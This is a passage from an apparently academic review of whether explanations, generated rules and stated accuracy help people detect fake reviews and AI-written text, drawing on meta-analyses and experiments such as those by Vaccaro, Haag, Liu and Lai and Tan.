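The table assumes that the person has no new kind of evidence. Someone who can see a booking record that the machine cannot has higher sensitivity and makes errors that are less related to the machine's. Hemmer and colleagues tested this kind of advantage by asking people to value houses with the help of a model trained on tabular data. When people also saw a photograph of the house, which the model could not use, the team did better than either the person or the model alone. Such an advantage lasts only until someone gives the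 machine the missing information.

An estimate of the limit therefore applies only to one model and one source of cases. GPT-5-mini was already a small model when Xu and colleagues tested it, and stronger models would probably make fewer errors on the same questions. Deception cases may also get harder if better models write the deceptive messages. If the cases stay the same, repeating the estimate for a new model takes little work because researchers can reuse people's unaided answers.

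## The average effect of explanations across studies

People usually gain much less from a machine's judgement than they could. Explanations are one proposed remedy, but on average they help very little. Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, suggest that people who see a verdict with an explanation will be more accurate than people with no help, and about as accurate as people who see the verdict alone. If the machine is the better detector, they will probably still be less accurate than the machine. A designer should expect these results unless there is better evidence about the particular task.

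### Teams compared with the better of person and machine

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, searched three databases for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Papers had to report the performance of people alone, the machine alone, and the two together. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified, and these described 106 experiments. Many experiments tested several versions of the help or measured performance in several ways, so there were 370 effect sizes.

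Other sources describe the same material with different counts. The preprint, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), gives the 106 studies and 370 effect sizes as "over 100" and "over 300". Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, refer to 74 studies, meaning papers. The first draft covered only 25 papers, according to Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, and grew after reviewers complained that it was too narrow.

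The effect sizes are Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If participants' accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, which is fairly common in these experiments, a g of 0.5 means a gain of five points.

People working with a machine did much better than people alone (g = 0.64, 95% interval 0.53 to 0.74), but on average they did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23, interval −0.39 to −0.07). The team beat both when people were better than the machine (g = 0.46), but did worse than the machine when the machine was better (g = −0.54).

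Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), who kept the interface and machine accuracy the same across different tasks.

| Task | People alone | Machine alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Bird images | 81% | 73% | 90% |

They hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. Part of the reason may simply be that people who are right on 81% of cases are likely to know the answer to more of the cases the machine gets wrong than people who are right on 55%.

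The type of task also mattered. For decision tasks, in which people choose between options, the g against the better party was −0.27. Detection tasks belong to this group. For creation tasks, such as writing text or making an image, g was 0.19, but this estimate came from only 34 effect sizes and its interval included zero. Vaccaro and colleagues analysed each factor separately, so their analysis does not show how much of this difference arose because machines were stronger, relative to people, in one type of task than in the other.

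They found no significant difference between teams that had explanations and teams that did not, and suggested that researchers put less emphasis on explanations. But this is weak evidence about explanations, because the analysis mostly compares experiments that had them with different experiments that did not, and these may also differ in their tasks, machines and participants. The analysis could also easily miss a small benefit, because the margin of error on the overall average was already 0.16 in each direction, and it is generally wider when the data are split into groups.

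### Adding an explanation to the verdict

A better test compares people within the same experiment, some of whom see only the machine's advice while others also see an explanation. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled such comparisons from 27 articles on classification tasks, including spotting toxic comments, poisonous mushrooms and rotten strawberries. It excluded experiments in which the same person tried several kinds of help, because people carry over what they learn from one to the next.

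In comparisons involving 7,706 participants, explanations raised performance by an average of 0.09 standard deviations (interval 0.01 to 0.16). If the standard deviation is 10 percentage points, that is about one percentage point of accuracy. By comparison, the heatmap in Lai and Tan's hotel experiment came with an exceptional gain of 10.6 points over the verdict alone.

The true average may be even smaller. Haag rated each study's risk of bias with a standard checklist for randomised trials, which covers problems such as unclear assignment to groups and selective reporting. The benefit of explanations was 0.05 in low-risk studies (interval −0.04 to 0.14) and 0.28 in high-risk ones (0.11 to 0.45). Without the high-risk studies, the pooled estimate was 0.07 and no longer statistically significant (−0.01 to 0.15). Only four of the 33 studies had a high risk of bias, so the size of the difference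 between low-risk and high-risk studies is uncertain, but the average effect is small whether or not those four are included.

Haag also compared three types of explanation. Feature attributions show which parts of a case influenced the verdict, for example by highlighting words. Example-based explanations show similar cases. Counterfactuals mostly describe a change to the case that would have altered the verdict, but Haag also included in this group rules describing changes that would not have altered it.

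| Type of explanation | Gain over unexplained advice (g) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Example-based | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| Counterfactual | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

Only the gain from feature attributions differs significantly from zero, but this does not show that they work best. Their interval is narrower and lies entirely within the interval for examples. A direct test found no significant difference between the types (p = 0.49). Haag suggests that an explanation's effect depends on whether it presents information in a form that suits the task, but this could not be tested with the data.

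An earlier meta-analysis produced almost the same estimate as the newer one, but with much less data and much less precision. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) covered only nine articles, though it reports 44 "studies" because it counts every version of the help as a separate study. Eleven comparisons of explained with unexplained advice gave a g of 0.07, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.30, so the evidence at that point was compatible with slight harm or a moderate benefit.

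The two meta-analyses distinguish explained from unexplained advice differently. Schemmer and colleagues counted a confidence score as an explanation, whereas Haag allowed confidence scores in the unexplained group. If confidence scores help people, Haag's method would yield a smaller estimate of the benefit that explanations add.

### Three comparisons behind the conflicting claims

Claims that explanations do or do not help often rest on different comparisons. In one experiment included in the earlier meta-analysis, Buçinca and colleagues (2020) showed people photographs of meals and asked whether the fat content was above a threshold. Participants were right 46.5% of the time without help, 68% when shown only the machine's verdict, and 74% when the verdict came with an explanation. The machine alone was right 75% of the time. Accuracy with explained verdicts was therefore 27.5 percentage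 points higher than with no help, six points higher than with verdicts only, and one point lower than the machine's.

The pooled results follow the same pattern.

| Help | Baseline | Source | Pooled g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained advice | No help | Haag | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Explained advice | No help | Schemmer and colleagues | 0.59 | 0.39 to 0.79 |
| Any machine help | No help | Vaccaro and colleagues | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
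| Explained advice | Unexplained advice | Haag | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| Explained advice | Unexplained advice | Schemmer and colleagues | 0.07 | −0.15 to 0.30 |
| Any machine help | Machine alone, where it was better than people | Vaccaro and colleagues | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Any machine help | Better of person and machine | Vaccaro and colleagues | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |

Comparing people who receive explained advice with people who receive no help measures the combined effect of the verdict and the explanation, so it can't show how much the explanation adds. This comparison suits an organisation deciding whether to introduce a machine. An organisation that already shows verdicts and is considering adding explanations needs a comparison with unexplained advice. A comparison with the machine alone matters if the organisation could let the machine decide.

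The rows come from different sets of experiments, so subtracting one row from another does not give the effect of a bare verdict. The three meta-analyses are also not independent, since all of them include the experiments by Bansal and colleagues. The figures for help against no help may also be too high. Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that experiments were more likely to be published if the team beat people alone, although Haag did not find this in a smaller set of studies.

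A team of doctors and machines can outperform unaided doctors even if the machine's explanations add nothing, so confusing baselines can make a whole field look more successful than it is. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026), a review of 140 studies, found that most of them reported benefits for teams of people and machines, but that researchers defined effectiveness inconsistently.

Explained advice can also be compared with another way of using the same machine. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compared it with a procedure that combines independent judgements from people and the machine. The procedure was more accurate in 11 of 16 comparisons. It did worse only on Lai and Tan's hotel reviews, where people had little to contribute.

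### How far the averages apply

The results vary so much that an average is a poor forecast for any single system. In the comparison with the better party, Vaccaro and colleagues attribute 97.7% of the variation between effect sizes to something other than sampling error. Schemmer and colleagues calculated that the true effect of explained over unexplained advice in a new study would be expected to fall between −0.59 and 0.74, a range from a substantial loss to a large gain.

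The effect can change direction between tasks even when the kind of explanation stays the same. Alufaisan and colleagues (2021) gave people rules describing how the machine reached its prediction. When people predicted whether defendants would reoffend, their accuracy was 63.9% with the machine's prediction alone and 60% with the rules added. When they predicted whether someone had a high income, it was 70% with the prediction alone and 73% with the rules added.

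Such extremes appear to be uncommon in Haag's data. Removing the five most unusual of 68 comparisons reduced the share of variation that sampling error could not explain from 50% to 15%, but only changed the average from 0.09 to 0.10. Removing the most extreme results always makes the rest look more consistent, but the small change in the average shows that it does not depend on a few outliers.

Some of the variation may come from the material people judge. In the meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues, explained advice had an effect size (g) of 0.72 for text and 0.01 for tables of data, compared with no help. Both figures include the benefit of the verdict as well as the explanation, so the result for text doesn't show that explanations themselves help people detect fake reviews. Seven of the eight results for tables involved predicting the behaviour of defendants, so the figure for tables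 may reflect that task more than the format of the data.

Many of the participants were online workers with no training in the task, and experts might make better use of explanations. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference by type of participant, and the results for doctors are mixed. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the machine's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant.

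Explanations did help dermatologists in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, where accuracy averaged over the two classes rose from 79.9% with plain advice to 82.7% with explained advice. That is a g of roughly 0.3, well above Haag's average. But of the 76 dermatologists, 34 improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. *Beyond AI advice* found no gain from explanations in a different dataset of expert dermatologists. Expertise may be necessary for some explanations to work, but it is not sufficient.

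The experiments also differ from ordinary work. Berger and colleagues found that the typical experiment in the Vaccaro data had one session, a median of 30 cases, no practice and no outcome feedback, and that explanations were associated with better results when participants did get feedback. A fraud analyst who uses the same system for months has more opportunity to learn when its explanations are unreliable, provided the analyst eventually finds out the correct answers.

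Most of the machines in these experiments are now old. The search by Vaccaro and colleagues ended in June 2023, and Haag did not cover free-form explanations written by language models. Experiments from 2026 give little sign that these help people much more than the types Haag did cover.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations in ordinary language raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode wrong advice 40% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. Performance improved, but there was no evidence that people got better at telling good advice from bad.

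In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered after seeing the machine's prediction and again after seeing an explanation, sometimes from a language model. Their accuracy stayed at 33.7% when the prediction was wrong and fell from 64.8% to 62% when it was right. The experiment was too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

Making explanations more persuasive does not seem to help. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 30% of the participants who saw only the prediction were more accurate than the machine. The share was similar with neutral explanations and lower with persuasive ones. iStart's trade-press article *AI explanations may do more harm than good* reports a study in which evaluators screened real entries to a social impact competition run through MIT Solve. Recommendations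 alone improved the evaluators' decisions. Adding a narrative explanation made the evaluators more likely to follow the advice but did not improve their decisions.

Average accuracy also counts all errors equally. One of the journal's reviewers objected that organisations often keep people involved to catch rare, serious mistakes, which hardly affect an average. Vaccaro and colleagues accepted the point and recommended measures that account for how serious each kind of error is. Suppose an explanation helps a radiologist catch one more tumour in 1,000 scans but also leads to two more false alarms. Accuracy would fall by 0.1 percentage points, and the hospital might still consider the explanation worthwhile.

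## Giving people rules and hypotheses about what to look for

Adding an explanation to a verdict helps little on average. An alternative is to leave out the verdict and give people general rules or hypotheses to apply themselves.

In *Literature Meets Data*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had a language model write rules of this kind and gave people three of them. According to these rules, genuine reviews are more likely to balance praise with complaints, to mention the dates or particular circumstances of the stay, and to describe the room in sensory detail. Such rules can conflict. The fake review from the study by Ott and colleagues, about an anniversary stay with a husband, is all praise and describes little of the room, which suggests that it is fake, but it also mentions a particular circumstance, the anniversary, which suggests that it is genuine. The real review of the same hotel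 is also all praise, so the rule about balance wrongly suggests that it is fake.

People who are given only rules have no machine answer to copy, so they must decide for themselves. They can also use knowledge that the machine lacks, as Lai, Liu and Tan point out in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020). Their classifier treats the word "Chicago" as a sign that a hotel review is fake, because people who imagine a stay tend to name the city instead of specific places in it. In a review of a New York hotel, "Chicago" may only be there as a comparison, and someone who knows the reason for the rule can see that it does not apply.

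Rules don't help people weigh the signs against each other, which a classifier does well. A wrong rule can also mislead people on every case where they apply it, whereas a wrong verdict affects only one.

### How HypoGeniC finds rules in labelled examples

Liu and colleagues built on HypoGeniC, a method that Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2024. A language model both proposes the rules and tries them out, under different instructions. With the settings that Liu and colleagues used, it works like this:

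1. The model reads ten labelled reviews and proposes rules. Each rule states what marks a genuine review and what marks a fake.
2. The model labels the same reviews again, using one rule at a time, and the program records how often each rule gives the right answer.
3. The program goes through a training set of 200 labelled reviews. On each new review, the ten highest-scoring rules each produce a label, and the program updates their scores.
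4. If too many of those rules get a review wrong, it goes into a pool of failures. Once the pool holds ten reviews, the model reads them and writes new rules to account for them.
5. The program keeps the 20 best rules, empties the pool and carries on.

A rule's score, or reward, is

accuracy + α√(log t / n)

where n is the number of examples on which the model has tried the rule, t is the number of examples the program has reached, and α sets the size of the bonus for rules with a short record. Liu and colleagues set α to 0.5. Suppose t is 100, and one rule has been right on 70% of 20 examples while another has been right on 75% of 80. With natural logarithms, the bonus is 0.24 for the first rule and 0.12 for the second. The first scores 0.94 and outranks the second, at 0.87, although it has been less accurate so far.

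The bonus comes from a family of algorithms for choosing between options with uncertain payoffs. A rule with only 20 trials might be much more accurate than its record so far, and ranking it higher gets it more trials. If both rules reached 80 trials with their accuracy unchanged, their bonuses would be equal and the more accurate rule would rank first.

The formula measures accuracy when a language model applies the rule, and other models or people may do worse with it. Liu and colleagues checked this by having one model use rules that another had written. In 11 of 20 comparisons, accuracy fell by less than five points or rose. But in one test on AI-written stories, Llama-3.1-70B was right 81.3% of the time with its own rules, while GPT-4o-mini was right only 57% with the same ones. (Both are 2024 models.) People differ from either model far more than the two models differ from each other,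 so a high score does not guarantee that people can use the rule.

### Adding what researchers already know

Rules based on 200 examples may not apply to much beyond them, so Liu and colleagues also used published research. They collected up to ten papers on each task by hand. A language model then summarised what each paper found about telling the classes apart and wrote rules from the summaries.

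They combined the two sources in two ways. In one, HypoRefine, the model writes its first rules from both the examples and the summaries. Each later batch of rules goes through six rounds of revision, based alternately on the reviews that earlier rules misclassified and on the paper summaries. HypoRefine then selects among the revised rules the same way HypoGeniC does.

The other way is to combine two separate lists. The reward favours rules that fit the examples at hand, so it can push out a rule from the literature that would hold up better elsewhere. To prevent this, the program removes rules that repeat each other, takes the ten most accurate from the HypoGeniC or HypoRefine list, and fills the remaining ten places at random from the literature list.

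The table shows how often GPT-4o-mini was right when it used each list on unfamiliar material. The reviews came from other cities and websites, and the stories came from a different language model than the training stories did.

| Help given to GPT-4o-mini | Hotel reviews | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Three labelled examples, no rules | 65.6% | 64.2% |
| Rules from papers only | 59.2% | 54.0% |
| HypoGeniC | 75.2% | 68.6% |
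| HypoRefine | 77.8% | 63.3% |
| Union of papers and HypoGeniC | 72.4% | 69.2% |
| Union of papers and HypoRefine | 77.2% | 63.0% |

Revising the rules based on research helped with reviews but hurt with stories, and the same happened with Llama. Liu and colleagues suggest that the revisions made good rules for stories worse because research on AI-written text offers few cues that a reader could interpret.

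People cannot reliably tell whether a rule works from how convincing it sounds. Google's NotebookLM also drew rules from the papers, and thirty people with graduate degrees in social science rated them 3.65 out of 5 for plausibility. But when GPT-4o-mini used NotebookLM's rules, it was right on only 53% of the unfamiliar reviews.

### What people gained from three rules

Liu and colleagues tested the rules with 60 people recruited online. Half, chosen at random, saw three rules, and the rest had no help. Each person judged 14 items and earned ten cents for every right answer.

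Participants distinguished stories written by GPT-4o-mini from stories written by people with 58.86% accuracy without rules and 73.05% with them (p = 0.01). On hotel reviews, accuracy was 57.14% without rules and 64.58% with them (p = 0.04). Participants marked which rules they had used for each item, and could mark several.

| Task | Rule, in brief | Share of judgements using it |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | People write in a more conversational way | 44.55% |
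| Stories | AI uses more elaborate description | 38.79% |
| Stories | People make more errors in grammar and punctuation | 34.55% |
| Reviews | Genuine reviews balance good and bad points, with examples | 50.00% |
| Reviews | Genuine reviews describe the hotel in sensory detail | 46.39% |
| Reviews | Genuine reviews mention dates or particular circumstances | 34.44% |

The rules participants saw on screen were longer than this. The most popular rule for stories began, "Human-written texts tend to have a more conversational tone and colloquial language", and then described AI text as more formal and lacking in idioms. The rules for reviews included sample sentences. Participants used no rule in 3.94% of judgements about stories and 7.5% of those about reviews.

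A gain of 14 points is large compared with most effects of explanations, but the experiment was small, and Liu and colleagues call it a proof of concept. If their tests were two-sided, the p-values imply that the true gain is plausibly between about 4 and 25 points for stories, and between nearly zero and about 15 for reviews.

Uneven exclusions may also have inflated the result. The attention checks removed five people from the group with rules and one from the group without. The remaining group sizes, 22 and 25, are consistent with the percentages for stories, which correspond to 225 right answers out of 308 and 206 out of 350. If the six excluded people had stayed in and guessed at random, the gain would have been about 10 points.

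People with rules also had to mark the ones they used, which may have made them read more carefully whatever the rules said. A third group with three useless rules would have shown how much of the gain came from the rules' content.

Liu and colleagues chose the three rules partly by their own judgement, from those whose removal reduced the model's accuracy the most. An organisation that adopted the top three from the program's list might get worse ones. The test was also short, whereas a moderator would have to apply the rules to hundreds of items. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), participants judged news items without rules, and after about 30 items they became less accurate and increasingly called items fake.

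The experiment measured an assistance gain but did not show complementarity. On similar hotel reviews, the two language models were right 71% and 73% of the time when they used the list that people's rules came from, compared with 64.58% for people. On similar stories, GPT-4o-mini was right 55% of the time with that kind of list. Llama was right 74% of the time, slightly more often than people, and 80% with the combined list from papers and HypoGeniC. The models had up to 20 rules, while people had three. A simple classifier trained on the hotel reviews does better still, at about 86%.

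No group in the experiment saw the machine's verdict, so the experiment cannot show whether rules are better than verdicts. The rules raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while in Lai and Tan's hotel experiment even the bare verdict raised it by 10.8. These figures come from different participants with different starting points, but they give no reason to prefer rules when people can see a good machine's verdict and the only aim is accuracy.

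### Rules that people read once and then had to remember

Lai and colleagues had already tried rules on the same kind of hotel reviews in a larger experiment, using six guidelines taken from scientific papers. According to these guidelines, fake reviews focus on things outside the hotel (such as a husband or a vacation), are more emotional, and contain more verbs, superlatives and phrases like "what a lovely day", while genuine reviews are more concrete, especially about space and location.

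Participants read the guidelines for at least 30 seconds and then judged 20 reviews without them. Other groups practised on ten reviews and learned the right answers, and one group had both kinds of tutorial. Each group had 80 people. Accuracy was about 60% after any of the tutorials, with no significant difference between them. The people who read the guidelines did significantly better than those with no training (p = 0.0175). Only two of the 480 participants did better than the machine.

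Interviews with 16 engineering students help explain why the gain was limited. All eight students who had seen the guidelines remembered a couple of them. The four whose tutorial consisted only of the guidelines found that six guidelines were too many to memorise. Students asked to have them on the screen while they judged. All 12 who had studied highlighted examples were confused about why particular words counted as signs. One couldn't "find a rhyme or reason for those words being genuine or deceptive". Lai and colleagues concluded that tutorials should also explain why a feature matters.

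Liu and colleagues' version avoided some of these problems by keeping three rules in view, with examples of what to look for. But nobody has compared the two versions in one experiment, and their rules were different.

Some of the six guidelines would be hard to use even with a perfect memory. Few readers count verbs, and a difference between two large groups of reviews may be too small to help much in judging one review. Suppose fake reviews exceed genuine ones by half a standard deviation on some feature, such as the number of superlatives. A reader who measured it perfectly would have a d′ of 0.5 and be right 60% of the time on an even mix of fake and genuine reviews. With more features of the same strength, the reader could reach 67% using three and 73% using six, if the features were unrelated and the reader weighted them correctly. Real readers would probably do worse, because they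 estimate the features by eye and the features are correlated.

Participants' opinions of the tutorials were a poor measure of how much the tutorials helped. About 90% of those who had both the guidelines and the examples found the training useful, the highest share of any group, but their advantage over people with no training was not statistically significant (p = 0.10). In Liu and colleagues' experiment, everyone given rules also called them helpful.

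### Cues written for one text

No one appears to have directly replicated Liu and colleagues' experiment. The closest recent test is by Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*. They also withheld the verdict, but gave people cues written for each text instead of general rules. Each cue began with "Look for" and named a feature of the wording or structure.

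The texts were Reddit posts from before ChatGPT's release and versions that GPT-5.4 wrote from summaries of them. Three leading models, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1, wrote the cues. Across 21,263 judgements, the 2,452 volunteers were right 51.3% of the time. They recognised 61.2% of the human posts and 41.2% of the AI posts, a d′ of about 0.06. According to Shu and colleagues, the models can detect AI text well themselves, but the cues they wrote tended to list signs of a human author for both kinds of text.

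Shu and colleagues then used the judgements to train a model to write better cues. They built a small predictor that estimates what people will decide after seeing a text and a set of cues. The open model Qwen 3.6 wrote eight sets of cues for each text, and the predictor estimated how likely a reader was to answer correctly with each set. They then trained Qwen to produce sets with higher estimates more often. In a new randomised experiment, people given the resulting cues were right 63.8% of the time, 8 to 13 percentage points more than with the alternatives. The method also worked for guessing a politician's party from a speech, where accuracy was 61.7%.

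This suggests that language models can learn to write useful cues, but need data on human decisions to do so. It is weaker evidence that general rules help, because a model that picks cues for one text can reveal how it would classify that text. A list of suspicious features hints that the text is AI-written, and people may have been following that hint. Counting their answers separately for texts that the model would misjudge would help to show whether they were.

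### Why people's own rules for AI text go wrong

People who get no rules from a machine still use their own. In *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2023) asked 4,600 people to judge whether a person or an AI had written profiles like those on dating, job and home-rental sites. Some profiles came from real websites, and GPT-3-era language models wrote the rest. In the three main experiments, people were right 50% to 52% of the time, but they agreed with each other more often than they would by chance, so they must have been using some of the same cues.

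Jakesch and colleagues measured which features made people suspect AI and which features actually went with AI.

| Feature of the profile | Effect on people's judgement | Actual association |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsensical content | More likely to suspect AI | More common in AI text |
| Repetition | More likely to suspect AI | More common in AI text |
| Grammatical problems | More likely to suspect AI | More common in human text |
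| Long words, unusual word pairs | More likely to suspect AI | More common in human text |
| First-person speech, family topics | More likely to assume a person | No significant association |

The first two cues were sound, but people gave them too little weight. Repetitive profiles were 47% more likely to be AI-written, but people were only 8% more likely to identify them as such. Jakesch and colleagues had a separate group mark profiles as nonsensical or repetitive without asking who wrote them. Classifying profiles as AI-written when at least one in three of these raters had marked them was 58.8% accurate, compared with 51.7% for people who judged the author directly. So people could see the useful signs, but lost the benefit by also relying on misleading ones.

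A rule can correct people who take a cue as a sign of the opposite of what it indicates. Many of Jakesch and colleagues' participants took bad grammar as a sign of AI, but in one of Liu and colleagues' rules for stories, it is associated with human writing. This may partly explain why the rules for stories helped more than the rules for reviews, though Liu and colleagues did not test each rule separately.

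Rules do not always help much. *A Cross-Cultural Assessment of Human Ability to Detect LLM-Generated Fake News* (2025) describes a 2021 experiment by Clark and colleagues on text from GPT-3. People began at chance and reached only 55% accuracy after training with guidelines, annotated examples or comparisons between human and AI text. Readers can do worse than chance when they rely on misleading cues. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* cites work in which readers identified AI-written poems with 46.6% accuracy.

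### Rules that reflect an accident of the data

A rule can predict the labels in one set of cases without describing a difference that holds in others. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (Sengupta, Marini and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from speeches in the US Congress. HypotheSAEs, a rule-finding method from 2025, identified the phrase "I ask unanimous consent" as a strong sign of a Republican speaker. But members of the majority party use the phrase more, and 95% of the speeches came from sessions with a Republican majority. In sessions with a Democratic majority, the phrase was instead a sign of a Democratic speaker.

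Sengupta and colleagues designed a newer method, ExperiGen, to catch such mistakes. One language model proposes a rule, and another turns it into a measurable feature and runs a statistical test that accounts for other explanations, such as which party held the majority. The first model then uses the result to revise the rule. The program keeps only rules that pass a significance test adjusted for the number of attempts. Experts who checked the accepted rules rejected fewer than 5%, compared with 20% to 25% for earlier methods.

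GPT-4o was right about 85.2% of hotel reviews from unfamiliar sources when it applied ExperiGen's rules, and 77.7% when it applied HypoGeniC's. On AI-written stories, the figures were 85% and 84%. Sengupta and colleagues had professors assess some of the rules as research ideas and tested one about web forms on real visitors, but they did not measure whether ExperiGen's rules help people detect anything.

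### Rules that stop being true

A correct rule about AI text can become wrong when the generator changes. In *When Detection Fails*, Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) compared tweets by people with tweets by GPT-4o, before and after they fine-tuned the model (trained it further on a small set of examples). They used at most 2,000 human tweets, and fine-tuning cost between 3 cents and $26 for each model in their study.

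The next table converts their results into the share of pairs someone would get right if they saw one human tweet and one AI tweet and picked the one with more of some feature as the AI's. Ties count as half.

| Pick the tweet with more... | Ordinary GPT-4o | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Emojis | 96% | 53% |
| Characters | 80% | 54% |
| Contractions | 70% | 49% |
| Hashtags | 63% | 36% |

The rule about emojis went from nearly perfect to nearly useless, and the rule about hashtags reversed. People judging the fine-tuned model's tweets were right 54% of the time. How well a rule works also depends on the kind of text. Liu and colleagues' rule for stories associates informal language with people, but when Dawkins and colleagues asked ordinary GPT-4o for casual tweets, it used more contractions than people did.

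Rules can still work when the generator changes. In Liu and colleagues' tests, HypoGeniC's rules worked about as well on stories from a second language model as on stories from the model that supplied the training examples. The two models came out in the same year, and neither had been trained to imitate the human stories. Rules are most likely to fail when someone deliberately makes the output more humanlike, or when a new model's output lacks the patterns the rules describe.

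Publishing a rule can also help the people it is meant to catch. Meng and colleagues point out that people could use guidelines for spotting fake reviews to tell a language model which patterns to avoid. Jakesch and colleagues similarly exploited the cues people already use, by selecting AI-written profiles with features that people associate with human authors. People judged 65.7% of these profiles to be human-written, compared with 51.7% of the profiles that people had written. The three rules for hotel reviews look vulnerable too, because a language model can easily invent a date, a complaint about the noise and a description of the sheets.

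Updating the rules is cheap if the examples are available. Running all of Liu and colleagues' rule-finding methods with GPT-4o-mini cost about 60 cents on average. But finding rules takes a couple of hundred recent cases with reliable labels, and someone running a covert campaign is unlikely to release the fine-tuned model that would supply them.

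## Explaining a verdict on a text, claim or transaction

A machine can give a verdict on each case, rather than general rules, and add highlighted words, its accuracy rate, a probability or a paragraph of reasons. Researchers have compared these additions on hotel reviews, logic questions, news and payments. The additions often make people more likely to follow the verdict, and occasionally help them notice when it is wrong.

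### Highlighted words, verdicts and stated accuracy

Lai and Tan tested nine versions of their hotel-review screen. Workers who saw highlighted words but no verdict, the least revealing kind of help, were slightly but significantly more accurate than those without help. Showing two similar reviews instead had no significant effect.

Even the small gain from highlighting may depend on what workers saw beforehand, because highlighting shows readers which words to look at but not which answer those words favour. All the workers first judged three practice reviews and learned the right answers. In one of the fakes, the word "my" was highlighted repeatedly, and one worker then looked for other reviews with a lot of "My's" and "I's". Lai and Tan suspect that the highlighting might not have helped at all without the practice reviews.

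Accuracy rose much further when workers saw the verdict.

| What workers saw with the review | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| Verdict | 61.9% |
| Verdict and two similar reviews | 69.7% |
| Verdict and heatmap | 72.5% |
| Verdict and stated accuracy of 87% | 74.6% |
| (Machine alone) | 87.0% |

Workers who saw the heatmap agreed with the machine on 78.7% of reviews. Together with their accuracy, this shows how well they told its right verdicts from its wrong ones. If they accepted a share *a* of the right verdicts and a share *b* of the wrong ones, then

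0.87a + 0.13b = 0.787 (agreement)

0.87a + 0.13(1 − b) = 0.725 (accuracy)

The second equation holds because there are only two possible answers, so anyone who rejects a wrong verdict is right. Solving the pair shows that workers accepted about 79% of the right verdicts (*a*) and 74% of the wrong ones (*b*), so they had little idea which to reject.

Lai and Tan also highlighted words at random. Workers who saw the random highlights agreed with the machine 73.4% of the time, significantly more often than workers who saw only the verdict. The real heatmap was more persuasive than the random one, so its content mattered, but some of its effect came simply from having words highlighted.

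Showing an accuracy figure also persuaded people to follow the machine for reasons unrelated to how high the figure was. Lai and Tan falsely told some workers that the machine was right about 70%, 60% or 50% of the time. With two possible answers, 50% is no better than chance, yet workers given that figure followed the machine more than workers given no figure. The effect largely disappeared when the screen added that 50% meant "correct 5 out of 10 times". Designers who state a machine's accuracy should probably use counts like this.

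### Advice without reasons

People also have their own ideas about how good a machine is. In *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*, Fu and Hanaki (2024) asked 87 students in Osaka to estimate what percentage of a Japanese news article a person had written. GPT-2, an older language model, had written all or part of 20 of the 30 articles. Students then saw an estimate from either GPT-4 or another student, without reasons, and could revise their own.

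Reliance was measured as the weight of advice, (final − initial)/(advice − initial). A student who moved from 40 to 60 after seeing advice of 80 gave it a weight of 0.5. On average, students gave GPT-4's advice a weight of 0.592 and other students' advice a weight of 0.326, although the two were almost equally good. On a scale where a perfect score is 100 and always answering "50%" scores 60.3, GPT-4's advice scored 72.1 and the students' advice 71.9.

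The students' own first estimates scored about 71, so giving the advice roughly equal weight was sensible. Those advised by GPT-4 ended with 73.4, a little above both their first estimates and the advice. By this standard, the larger error was ignoring other students. But in additional sessions in 2025, students gave more weight to linguists (0.551) than to ChatGPT (0.505), although the linguists' advice scored only 69.2. (The linguists had no financial incentive to be accurate, and the students did not know this.)

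GPT-4 was also asked a slightly different question, about how "real" and authentic the news was, with no mention of text written by AI. Purpose-built detectors may do better or worse, but the experiment still shows that an adviser's name can change how much people rely on advice of the same quality. An experiment on explanations should therefore describe the source of the verdict identically to every group.

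### Explanations from a machine no better than its users

The hotel classifier was so much more accurate than its users that almost anything that persuaded them to follow it helped them. Bansal and colleagues removed this advantage by choosing test items on which the machine was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 people online for three tasks. In two of them, participants judged whether reviews were mainly positive or negative, with beer reviews in one task and book reviews in the other. The third used four-choice logical-reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The machine was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions.

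Everyone with machine help saw its verdict and its confidence. Some people also saw explanations, which were highlighted passages for reviews and short written arguments for the LSAT. Bansal and colleagues tried three designs:

- The first explained only the machine's chosen answer.
- The second also gave the case for the runner-up.
- An adaptive version explained the chosen answer when the machine was confident and both answers when it was not.

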